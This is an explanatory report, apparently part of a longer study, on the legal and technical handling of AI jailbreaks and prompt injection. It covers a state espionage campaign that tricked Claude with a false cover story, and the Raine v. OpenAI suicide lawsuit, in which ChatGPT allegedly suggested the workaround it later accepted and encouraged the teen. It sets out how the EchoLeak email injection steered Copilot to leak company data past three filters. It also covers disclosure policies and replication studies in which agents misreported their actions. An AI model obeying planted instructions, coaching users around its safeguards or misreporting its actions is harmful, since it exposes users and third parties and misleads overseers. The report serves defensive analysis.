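Four private companies also tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI gave them more information than an ordinary user would have, including which safeguard had blocked each attempt, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI says it has added protections against them. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measured ordinary refusals and found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from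 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The answers that got through may not all be dangerous. Astra also answered 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99% for its predecessor.

### When a beaten safeguard has failed

Developers no longer promise that their safeguards are unbeatable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls full resistance to jailbreaks "probably impossible". OpenAI expects some universal jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them.

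Safes are a useful comparison because their makers rate them by how many minutes they resist a burglar with tools. A burglar who opens a 30-minute safe in 40 minutes has committed a crime, but the safe has met its rating. If the burglar opens it in two minutes, the owner also has a complaint against the maker.

The same reasoning can apply to a model. Each harmful answer is a lapse, since the model was trained to refuse. The product as a whole has failed if it can be jailbroken with much less effort than its developer stated, or than competing products require. The first comparison is difficult because "considerable time and effort" is too vague to hold a developer to. Tests that run the same attacks on several products, such as FAR.AI's, are a firmer basis for judging whether a product has failed.

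A stricter standard, under which any jailbreak counts as a product failure, restricts legitimate users too. In June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone until 1 July. The researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's first statement, quoted by Willison (2026), called this a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests, including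 some from programmers trying to fix the kind of flaw that attackers exploit.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 to 4 and takes account of four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
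- how easily others could obtain it.

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, whatever the other three scores would have been. This rule makes sense for deciding which repairs are urgent, but it would be a poor test of whether a product has failed, because a developer could escape criticism whenever its competitors' models were equally easy to abuse.

If refusals are judged by how much effort it takes to get around them, the evidence suggests that Claude's failed in the espionage campaign. A false story about one's employer takes almost no effort to invent, and a developer could easily have foreseen it. This judgement is tentative because Anthropic has not published how many attempts the operators needed, or how long they worked before it noticed them. Anthropic's monitoring did better than the refusals because it caught the group, although only after some of the intrusions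 had succeeded.

FAR.AI estimated that a jailbreak of the best-protected models would cost over $14,000. That may be too expensive for a teenager or a small-time fraudster, but a state intelligence service could easily afford it. Against a group like GTG-1002, a strong safeguard is useful mainly because it gives the developer time to notice the attack.

### Models that nobody can recall

All the repairs so far depend on the developer running the model on its own computers, or at least controlling access to it. But the developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy. Users can leave out any separate classifiers, and can remove the model's tendency to refuse by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. The developer cannot see what they do with the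 model or ban them from using it.

**Example – two developers and one gang**

A criminal gang uses two models to write malicious software. One runs on its developer's own servers, and the developer of the other has published the model's weights.

Police tell both developers about the gang. The first developer closes the gang's accounts and adds a filter for similar requests, which also protects against misuse by other users.

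The second developer trains and publishes a safer version. The gang has no reason to download it and keeps using the copy it already has.

Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. In the worst case, a user trains the refusals out of a model and no longer needs to trick it, so the term "jailbreak" does not quite fit. The altered model does what that user has set it to do, so its harmful answers are misuse and not a malfunction. The developer's share of responsibility then lies mainly in publishing the weights while knowing that some users would remove the safeguards and that it could not take the model back.

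Developers could try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight biology models whose developers had filtered the training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but its effects would not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Filtering is harder for cybersecurity because programmers need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

Publishing a model's weights has benefits, such as letting defenders and researchers study and adapt the model without asking its developer. The risk depends on how capable the published models are, and they are catching up with closed ones. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. At that pace, open-weight models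 would have reached the level of the best closed models of September 2025 by the summer of 2026. A group that wanted to repeat the espionage campaign today might be able to use an open-weight model instead of deceiving a developer.

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described attackers using cheap open models and illicitly resold access to other models. When someone buys resold access, the developer still controls the model and can improve its safeguards, but banning an account may only affect the reseller or the person whose account was stolen, while the buyer switches to another. When someone downloads a model, the developer cannot ban them or update the safeguards on their copy. Companies that rent out computers to run open-weight models can still refuse customers, but they cannot stop an attacker who owns the hardware. The remaining defence is for the targeted organisations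 to fix the flaws in their own systems before attackers use a model to find them.

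## Raine v. OpenAI: a user's workaround as a legal defence

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit in San Francisco, the user who allegedly got round a chatbot's safeguards was the person who died, whereas the spies who jailbroke Claude set out to harm other people. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of long conversations with ChatGPT. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI argues in its defence that Adam misused the product.

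### What the parents allege

The original *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims. Two rest on strict liability, under which a maker can owe damages for a defective product even if it wasn't careless, and two rest on negligence, which requires carelessness. Each pair has one claim that the design was defective and one that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger. The remaining three are for unfair competition, wrongful death, and the losses Adam could have claimed had he lived. The parents want damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to add safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

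The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, came to treat it as his closest confidant, and was spending nearly four hours a day on it by March 2025. ChatGPT sometimes pointed him to crisis services, but it also gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. The lawyers say OpenAI's role would have stayed hidden if his parents had not searched his devices. The breach-notification laws that led to the disclosure of the Instagram figures did not apply, because they cover stolen data and none was stolen here.

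According to the complaint, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. It never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT refuses requests for the text of copyrighted books. The complaint also says the software gave the last image Adam uploaded a risk score of 0%. That score seems to weaken the claim that OpenAI saw the danger and ignored it, but it also suggests that the software missed a serious risk.

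The lawyers emphasize two changes to OpenAI's rules for the model. Until May 2024, the rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content outright. Five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI replaced this with an instruction to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care". The complaint says elsewhere that the rules still required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, but also to assume good intentions and not to ask users what they meant.

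These details affect whether Adam's workaround was a jailbreak, because a jailbreak has to bypass a refusal. If OpenAI had withdrawn the refusal, Adam had less to bypass than the company's defence implies. If the refusal was still in force, the model's other instructions made it easy to bypass.

### OpenAI's answer

In its answer, filed on 25 November 2025, OpenAI argues that Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm, "in whole or in part" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*). OpenAI also doubts how far anyone can attribute his death to a "cause", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*.

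OpenAI's defence relies heavily on its terms of use, which forbid users from asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI says Adam bypassed those measures, according to Storyboard18, an Indian trade news site. Under a clause limiting OpenAI's liability, users also agree not to rely on the output as their only source of truth.

OpenAI also disputes the family's version of events. It says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, as MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports. It also says he had a history of depression and suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted selectively from his chats, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal to provide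 context.

The words "in whole or in part" cover two defences. OpenAI owes nothing if misuse was the whole cause, but may still owe reduced damages if misuse was part of the cause.

### The family's reply

The parents' most direct reply is that ChatGPT suggested the workaround. According to the amended complaint, ChatGPT answered one of Adam's questions by mentioning an innocent purpose it could help with. The same message said it would also be there for him if his reasons were personal. When ChatGPT later hesitated over a question, Adam claimed the innocent purpose and got his answer. The parents' lawyers say this taught him how to get past the safeguards, even though ChatGPT had recognised that he was probably asking for himself.

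If the full transcripts confirm that ChatGPT suggested the workaround, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable, even if nobody at the company intended the suggestion. A false statement of purpose is one of the most obvious ways to deceive a chatbot, and the group that jailbroke Claude also used one.

The Shib Daily's *OpenAI Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safety Before Fatal Suicide Case* reports that the family's lawyer also said OpenAI could not account for Adam's final hours, in which the chatbot offered him encouragement and help with a note. The 100 referrals to help are useful to both sides, because they show a safeguard working many times but also suggest that ChatGPT continued conversations after ample signs of danger.

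### Where the case stands

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped the Raines' suit with 11 others against OpenAI and paused them all until a single judge could take charge (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI had supported the grouping over the Raines' opposition. Judge Ethan Schulman now has the cases, and in August he approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

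Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits and the parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside strict liability. Even if OpenAI wins that argument, the negligence claims can continue.

In the best-known ruling on the question, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, let product liability claims go ahead in May 2025 against Character.AI, whose chatbot a 14-year-old had used before his suicide. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. The ruling does not bind a California court, and the Raines' case involves both design and ideas. A memory feature or a failure to end conversations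 is a matter of design, while a sentence that romanticises death looks more like an idea. A safeguard that a user can bypass with a false excuse is probably a matter of design too.

### Design defect

California courts use two tests for a defective design, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the second, it is defective if the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. Once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

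For the workaround, the first test depends on whether ordinary users, or their parents, would expect ChatGPT to keep refusing after a teenager who has talked about suicide offers a new reason for asking. The second depends on whether OpenAI could have used a better design at a reasonable cost. The family's lawyers suggest that ChatGPT could have taken into account everything Adam had told it and ended the conversation.

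OpenAI can reasonably argue that abrupt refusals can also do harm, since they may turn away someone who needs to talk. This argument supports continuing the conversation more than it supports giving information about suicide methods. A model can keep talking to a distressed person while withholding that information, whatever reason the person gives for asking.

The complaint also relies on OpenAI's test results. GPT-4o got a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked it one question at a time, but 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges. OpenAI published the lower figure in August 2025 alongside its next model, and the plaintiffs' lawyers infer that the company had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before release. If they are right, a jury could find OpenAI negligent for not testing the product the way people use it.

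OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also describes new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. California law doesn't let claimants use later repairs to prove negligence, but the state's Supreme Court allowed them as evidence in strict liability cases in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). Whether a jury can treat OpenAI's changes as evidence of a defect may therefore depend on whether ChatGPT counts as a product.

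### Misuse as a defence

Misuse is much narrower as a legal defence than in ordinary speech. In California, a manufacturer escapes liability for misuse only if it proves that the misuse was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. A chair maker should expect people to stand on chairs, even if a label forbids it, but need not expect anyone to prop up a car with one.

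A court would therefore have to find that OpenAI could not reasonably have foreseen that a user in Adam's position would give a false reason for a question. The terms of use are poor evidence for this because, although they prohibit bypassing safeguards, the prohibition also shows that OpenAI expected some users to try.

On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", and that it had learned this "over time". This helps the family, but OpenAI wrote it more than four months after Adam's death, and the question is what the company knew, or should have known, while he was using the product.

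The terms are also open to challenge as a contract. California lets minors, or their heirs if the minor has died, cancel most contracts. Its courts do not let a maker use contract terms to escape strict liability for a consumer's injuries. The clause about relying on the output as a source of truth seems irrelevant, because the parents' main complaint is that ChatGPT gave their son information and encouragement, whether or not the information was accurate.

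### Superseding cause

A superseding cause is a later act that relieves a defendant of liability for harm that its earlier mistake helped cause. OpenAI could argue that either the workaround or the suicide was a superseding cause. Courts mainly consider whether the defendant could have foreseen the later act and the kind of harm that followed. An act rarely counts as a superseding cause if the defendant had a duty to guard against it.

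Suicide has often been an exception. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a person whose negligence harms someone's mental health is not liable for a resulting suicide if the victim understood the act and could resist the impulse. This older rule favours OpenAI on the negligence claims. The parents can reply that the safeguards were meant to prevent suicide, and that their son was a minor in a severe crisis. A jury would have to judge his state of mind as well as what OpenAI could foresee.

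Foreseeability may be harder to prove when a user harms someone else. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is less convincing in the Raines' case because the complaint quotes Adam repeatedly telling ChatGPT what he intended to do.

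Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that in April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in favour of a related state case. One of his reasons was that a developer's knowledge of the risk of self-harm may differ from its knowledge of the risk to others.

### Comparative fault

If the workaround was foreseeable, it does not defeat the claim, but it can reduce the damages. Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame, and the claimant's compensation falls by the claimant's share. California adopted this rule for negligence in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975) and extended it to strict liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). If a jury assigned Adam a share of the blame, his parents would recover less, but the jury would have to compare his conduct with that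 of a careful 16-year-old, not an adult.

**Example – a false claim to be an electrician**

A developer sets a home-repair chatbot to withhold instructions for dangerous electrical work. A homeowner falsely claims to be a qualified electrician, follows the instructions the chatbot then gives and suffers serious burns, with losses totalling $1 million.

The jury finds that the developer knew users made such claims and could have built a better safeguard. It puts 60% of the blame on the developer and 40% on the homeowner, who therefore recovers $600,000.

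The homeowner would have recovered nothing if the jury had found that the false claim was unforeseeable and was the only cause of the injury.

In its 60–40 verdict, the jury blamed the accident on both misuse and a product failure, and assigned each a percentage. The law has no formula for these percentages, so another jury could divide the blame differently on the same evidence.

### Eight states and a different use of the same fact

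On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The harms they list include encouraging suicide or failing to discourage it. They also object to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app.

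The states point out in their complaints that some of ChatGPT's guardrails are easy to circumvent, and they use this as evidence against OpenAI. In the Raines' case, OpenAI uses the circumvention as a defence. The states' approach also avoids much of the argument about misuse and intervening acts, because a charge that OpenAI misled the public depends mostly on what OpenAI said and whether it was true, and much less on what one user did with the product.

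Openly admitting that users can get past its safeguards helps protect a developer from accusations that it deceived the public, but makes it harder for the developer to argue that a particular workaround was unforeseeable.

### When the user is also the person harmed

Comparing Adam's workaround with a hostile outsider's attack is misleading in several ways, the first of which concerns damages. Suppose the homeowner in the example had told no lies, and a stranger had hidden false wiring instructions in a web page that the chatbot read. The jury finds the stranger and a careless developer equally at fault, but the stranger has vanished. Of the $1 million in damages, $600,000 is for medical bills and lost wages and $400,000 is for pain and suffering.

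In California, a developer with 50% of the blame can owe all of the financial losses, $600,000, but only its own share of the other losses, $200,000. The total of $800,000 is more than the $600,000 it would owe with 60% of the blame if the injured user were responsible for the rest. This is because an injured user's share is deducted from the claim, while an absent attacker's share falls partly on the remaining defendant. Under European Union law, a third party's contribution does not reduce the maker's liability at all.

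An outside attacker also usually has their own purpose from the start. The parents say ChatGPT encouraged their son's dependence on it and his suicidal thoughts. If so, the product would be partly responsible for the intention behind the supposed misuse. OpenAI's evidence that he had those thoughts before he used ChatGPT weakens this claim, but does not rule out that ChatGPT made them worse.

The same uncertainty affects the test for a mixed incident, which is whether the harm would have happened without the weakness. If Instagram had compared two email addresses, the thieves could not have used that route into an account. Nobody can be as sure that Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had kept refusing. But a court does not need certainty. In California, a defect generally only has to be a substantial factor in the death, even if there were other causes.

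The usual remedies for misuse also make little sense here. Anthropic could protect strangers by banning the spies, but the user who worked around OpenAI's safeguards was also the person who needed protection. Safeguards against self-harm exist for people who may try to get past them, so a developer should expect such attempts, just as the builder of a swimming pool fence should expect children to try to climb it.

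## The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and how such flaws get repaired

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, exposed people who had only asked the assistant ordinary questions at work, whereas in the Raines' case OpenAI could point to something the user had done. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could email a company's employee and make Copilot send out the company's private data. Aim and Microsoft disclosed the flaw in June 2025, after Microsoft had repaired it.

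### How one email could leak a company's data

Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their mailbox, stored files, internal websites and chats. Software then gives the model the question along with whatever looks relevant.

EchoLeak was an indirect prompt injection. As Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, the attacker's email could be among the material Copilot gathered. The email contained instructions for the model to find the most sensitive information available to it and put that information into a web address in the answer. When the employee's browser displayed the answer, it would automatically contact that address, sending the information to the attacker.

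Security specialists call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim does not have to open the email or click anything. The attack still required the employee to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email, so it relied on normal use of the product but not on anybody's mistake.

Microsoft used a classifier to screen incoming text for injections, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list to restrict the addresses from which the page could load images. Aim's researchers got past all three safeguards. Their email got past the classifier because it read like an ordinary message to an employee, the filter did not recognise every kind of link, and one of the permitted addresses would pass a request on to an outside server. They could also get Copilot to leave the email out of its sources. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw, Reddy and Gujral (2025) write that the victim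 would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

### The repair, and whether anyone came to harm

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral call the patches "emergency" ones, but they date the first repairs to April and the full repair to May, about four months after the report. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

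They report that Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming text, and that Microsoft reportedly gave customers options to restrict its use of outside messages. These changes make it harder to get hostile text in and data out, but they don't make the model better at distinguishing instructions from information. Willison, who had already seen similar attacks on a dozen products, explains in a post also titled *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* that such repairs can still work because an attack like this needs private data, hostile text and a way to send the data out, all in the same system. Removing any one of them stops the attack.

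Repairing one flaw does not prevent others. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes a later chain of flaws, found by the security firm Varonis, that also let Copilot leak sensitive data. Microsoft repaired those flaws on its servers too.

According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports only that Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers. This more cautious claim is easier to defend, because a victim would have noticed little and only Microsoft could search its records. Still, nobody has produced evidence of a real theft. The OECD would call EchoLeak a hazard, an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle. The product was in real use,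 but the only known attackers were researchers running a test.

### Why "misuse" is the wrong word

The researchers broke into Copilot to report the flaw, not to cause harm. The employees at risk were using Copilot as Microsoft intended. Ravia adds that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, neither administrators' settings nor changes in users' behaviour could have prevented the attack.

If a criminal had used EchoLeak, the theft would have been a mixed incident, because it would have required both the criminal's email and Copilot's weakness. But the usual remedies for misuse would not have worked, because the attacker did not need a Copilot account that Microsoft could ban, and sending the email would not have broken any terms of use.

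The model's developer was also in a poor position to help. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Ravia, but Microsoft decided which files the model could see, how the answer appeared on the screen and which addresses the browser could contact. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and the official record of it lists only Microsoft's product.

### What a CVE number does

That record is numbered CVE-2025-32711. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw its own number. MITRE, an American nonprofit, authorises other organisations to assign the numbers, including many software companies that number flaws in their own products. Microsoft assigned this one, reserving the number on 9 April 2025 and publishing the record on 11 June, according to GCVE (2025), a database that reproduces CVE records. The record describes the flaw as "AI command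 injection" and puts it in the same broad family as SQL injection.

A CVE record describes a weakness in a product, lists the vendor and affected versions, and usually links to the vendor's notice. Whether a flaw gets a CVE number doesn't depend on an attacker's identity or motives, so EchoLeak qualified even though it had no known victims.

This arrangement depends on the vendor to repair the product. A CVE number creates no legal duty by itself, although European Union law requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Pressure to make repairs comes mostly from customers, whose security staff track CVE numbers and ask about any flaws that remain unrepaired.

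Most records also carry a severity score from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 (critical), while NIST gave it 7.5 (high) in the US National Vulnerability Database. The formula adds a figure for how easy the attack is to one for its impact. Both organisations gave 3.9 for ease, since the attacker needed no special access and no help from the user. For impact, NIST gave 3.6, counting only the loss of confidential data. Microsoft gave 4.7 because it also counted a small risk of altered data and judged that the attack crossed from one protected system into another. The formula also multiplies the total by 1.08 when an attack crosses such a boundary.

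The catalogue is better suited to software that customers install than to a service like Copilot. On 16 November 2026, about 18 months after Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, GCVE still displayed an automated forecast giving it a 7% chance of exploitation. But the catalogue number was useful because it publicly recorded a flaw that Microsoft could have repaired without telling anyone.

Whether a flaw gets repaired depends largely on whether the vendor agrees that it is a vulnerability. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes an injection that the security company found in a programming assistant made by GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The vendor replied that this was not a security issue because a feature called Workspace Trust, which asks programmers whether they trust a project's files, should deal with it. That answer makes the user responsible for prevention.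 Microsoft could not have given the same answer for EchoLeak, because users of Microsoft 365 Copilot had no comparable choice to make.

### How companies sort injections and jailbreaks

Many companies run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. The rules and severity scales of these programmes indicate which findings a company treats as security problems.

The response to a prompt injection usually depends on whether it harms someone else. Microsoft rates an injection as critical if it steals another user's data, or acts in another user's name, without a click. If the victim has to click, the rating is one level lower, "important". The March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accepted injections that secretly changed a victim's account. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme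 Google launched that October excludes prompt injections. But the new programme does cover stolen data and altered accounts, so Google appears to reward the harmful effect and to exclude injections that only change what a chatbot writes.

OpenAI (2026) accepts a report of prompt injection if a third party's text can take over a victim's agent and make it leak data or do something harmful. The attack must work at least half the time. That threshold keeps OpenAI's staff from spending time on flukes, but it can exclude dangerous attacks, since a much lower success rate would be enough for an attacker who can email every employee of a large company.

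The same companies treat jailbreaks mostly as a matter of content or policy. OpenAI excludes them from this programme and runs occasional private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons. Google sends people who find them to the feedback channels inside its products. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty and asks for reports by email, although its separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* seeks universal jailbreaks of its best-protected systems. Microsoft decides whether a report of harmful content is in scope but gives it no severity rating. It attributes such content to "system malfunctions or malicious use", which leaves open who is to blame. Red Hat, which sells business software, says it does not classify AI safety issues, such as harmful content, as security vulnerabilities.

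*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a survey of 264 vendors, found the same division. The vendors' published policies put prompt injection in scope in 10 of 14 mentions, compared with 3 of 11 for jailbreaking. The numbers are small because only 18% of the vendors mentioned AI flaws at all, and 36% offered no way to report any flaw.

In a policy quoted by Piao and colleagues, Google gives two reasons for rejecting reports of jailbreaks. The first, that a full remedy "may be completely infeasible", cannot explain why vendors treat jailbreaks and prompt injection differently, because prompt injection may have no full remedy either, and most vendors that mention it accept reports of it. The second, that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, explains the difference better. It is a reasonable argument when a user gets a chatbot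 to swear, but much less so for the spies who jailbroke Claude, because they harmed other organisations while working in their own sessions.

**Example – two reports about one travel assistant**

A researcher tests a travel company's AI assistant and finds two problems. Hidden text on a hotel's web page can make the assistant send a customer's passport details to the hotel. A persistent user can also get the assistant to write convincing fake letters from a bank.

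The company's security team rates the first problem as critical, sets a date for the repair and later publishes a notice. The second problem goes through a feedback form to the staff who adjust the assistant's refusals. They may fix it, but they don't have to give the researcher a date or publish a notice.

If a criminal uses the fake letters to rob pensioners, the second problem may turn out to have done more harm than the first.

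The division therefore affects who does the repair and whether outsiders can check it. An injection that qualifies goes to engineers who can change permissions, filters and code. A jailbreak goes to the people who train the model and its classifiers, and it usually gets no public number that outsiders could use to track the repair. The severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic drafted with other companies would fill part of this gap. Piao and colleagues found that most of the AI incidents they examined involved unsafe content, the kind of problem that vendors' policies are least likely to accept.

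### How well models resisted injection in 2026

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested resistance by rebuilding reported incidents on isolated computers, using a system called ROGUE-AI. Almost all of their 108 replications had a control version that lacked only the suspected cause. For an injection, the control replaced the hostile text with harmless text of the same length. Five AI models ran each version three times. Ordinary code then checked files, outgoing emails and other traces to determine whether harm had occurred, because agents often misreport what they did.

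In the 43 replications where an agent encountered instructions from an untrusted source, the models differed widely in how often they caused harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 7% of its sessions, GPT-5.6-sol in 9%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 22% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 28%. The controls produced harm at most 1% of the time, so the hostile text caused nearly all of it. FAR.AI found a similar spread between products for jailbreaks.

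The models did even better against the twelve replications that copied famous published injections against commercial products, including EchoLeak, which caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. This was partly luck, because the hostile text reached the model in only 108 of the 166 sessions for which Wang and colleagues had logs. They later reran eight of the attacks after adding details that the original reports had left out. Five succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, and between zero and four succeeded against each of the five newer models. EchoLeak never worked in their tests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 called EchoLeak's instructions an attack and refused to follow them.

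These results are good evidence of progress against known attacks but weaker evidence about new ones, because a determined attacker would write new text and test it on the current model first. The models also did much worse in the same study's 13 replications where the user had installed a tool or add-on that was malicious or that its author had changed after approval. In those sessions, the five models caused harm 49% to 73% of the time. An agent has much less reason to distrust a tool its user chose than an email from a stranger.

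### Limits outside the model

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed. Reddy and Gujral likewise consider ordinary language too flexible for the strict checks that stop SQL injection. Ravia explains that classifiers need many examples of real attacks to learn from, but attacks can be on almost any topic and in almost any tone or language.

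The usual reply, which David C also gives, is to limit what the model is allowed to do. Ezell and colleagues cite the attack on Copilot to show how an attacker can benefit when an agent has more access than its task requires. Ravia argues that an email from outside a company should not be able to direct the model to the company's internal information.

Wang and colleagues tested this reply by adding defences to some of their replications. They then adapted some of the attacks to get round the defences. The table shows the number of sessions that ended in harm, totalled across all five models.

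| Defence | Original version | Adapted version |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, labels or an AI monitor | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of permitted actions, limited passwords and spending caps | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Tracking where data came from before allowing a transfer | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |
| Asking the user to confirm | 0 of 135 | not tested |

The rows cover different incidents, so small differences between them mean little. The big change is in the second row, where harm rose from under 4% of sessions to 28% after the researchers adapted the attack. In those cases, the check recognised a harmful action by its form, and the researchers changed only the form. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's link filter for the same reason. Two of the three safeguards it defeated were ordinary software outside the model, so moving a safeguard outside the model does not guarantee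 that it will work. The stronger controls check where data comes from and where it is going, however the request is worded.

Such controls make an assistant less useful. With confirmation switched on, GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence. The user in the test was also simulated and approved only what the task called for, whereas real people who see the same question twenty times a day tend to click yes. Keeping outside email away from internal files would have stopped EchoLeak, but an assistant with that restriction could not compare a customer's complaint with the contract. The vendor, and to some extent the customer, decides how much usefulness to give up, which is a good reason to hold them responsible for the result.

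### Many demonstrations, few known victims

For their replications, Wang and colleagues collected 253 incidents involving AI agents that were first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. They verified 244 and kept the 199 that they could rebuild without training a model and in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm. Of these, 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products, and 76 of the 89 were prompt injections. Another 72 had harmed real users or companies, and of those only 2 were prompt injections and 62 involved no attacker.

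Prompt injection may simply have done little harm so far. Criminals have easier ways to steal data, and a vendor may repair a flaw like EchoLeak before any of them learn of it.

The count also depends on what people notice. Lost data was the most common harm in the wild, with 32 of the 72 cases, and the owner of a deleted database finds out quickly. Data theft is harder to notice because the original stays in place. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an injection against ChatGPT's research agent that researchers reported in June 2025. The agent sent the data out from OpenAI's own servers, so a company watching its employees' computers could have seen nothing unusual. Wang and colleagues found 10 cases of leaked data in the wild, but an unknown number of others may have gone undetected.

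Both sides of the comparison depend on which incidents people find and report. Researchers look for injections because they bring bounties and publicity, but nobody pays them to watch for accidental deletions by agents. Companies often prefer not to disclose data thefts, and the catalogue includes only public reports. It also puts 10 attack campaigns from security companies' threat reports in a separate group. Some of the 82 incidents it traces to untrusted instructions appear to belong in that group, so the 2 cases in the wild are not quite a full count of real attacks.

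Errors in labelling are a smaller worry. AI models assigned the labels, but another model relabelled the 72 real cases without seeing the original labels, and in 66 of them it agreed on whether there was an attacker. Even if the original labels were wrong in all six cases where they disagreed, most of the harm would still be classed as happening without an attacker.

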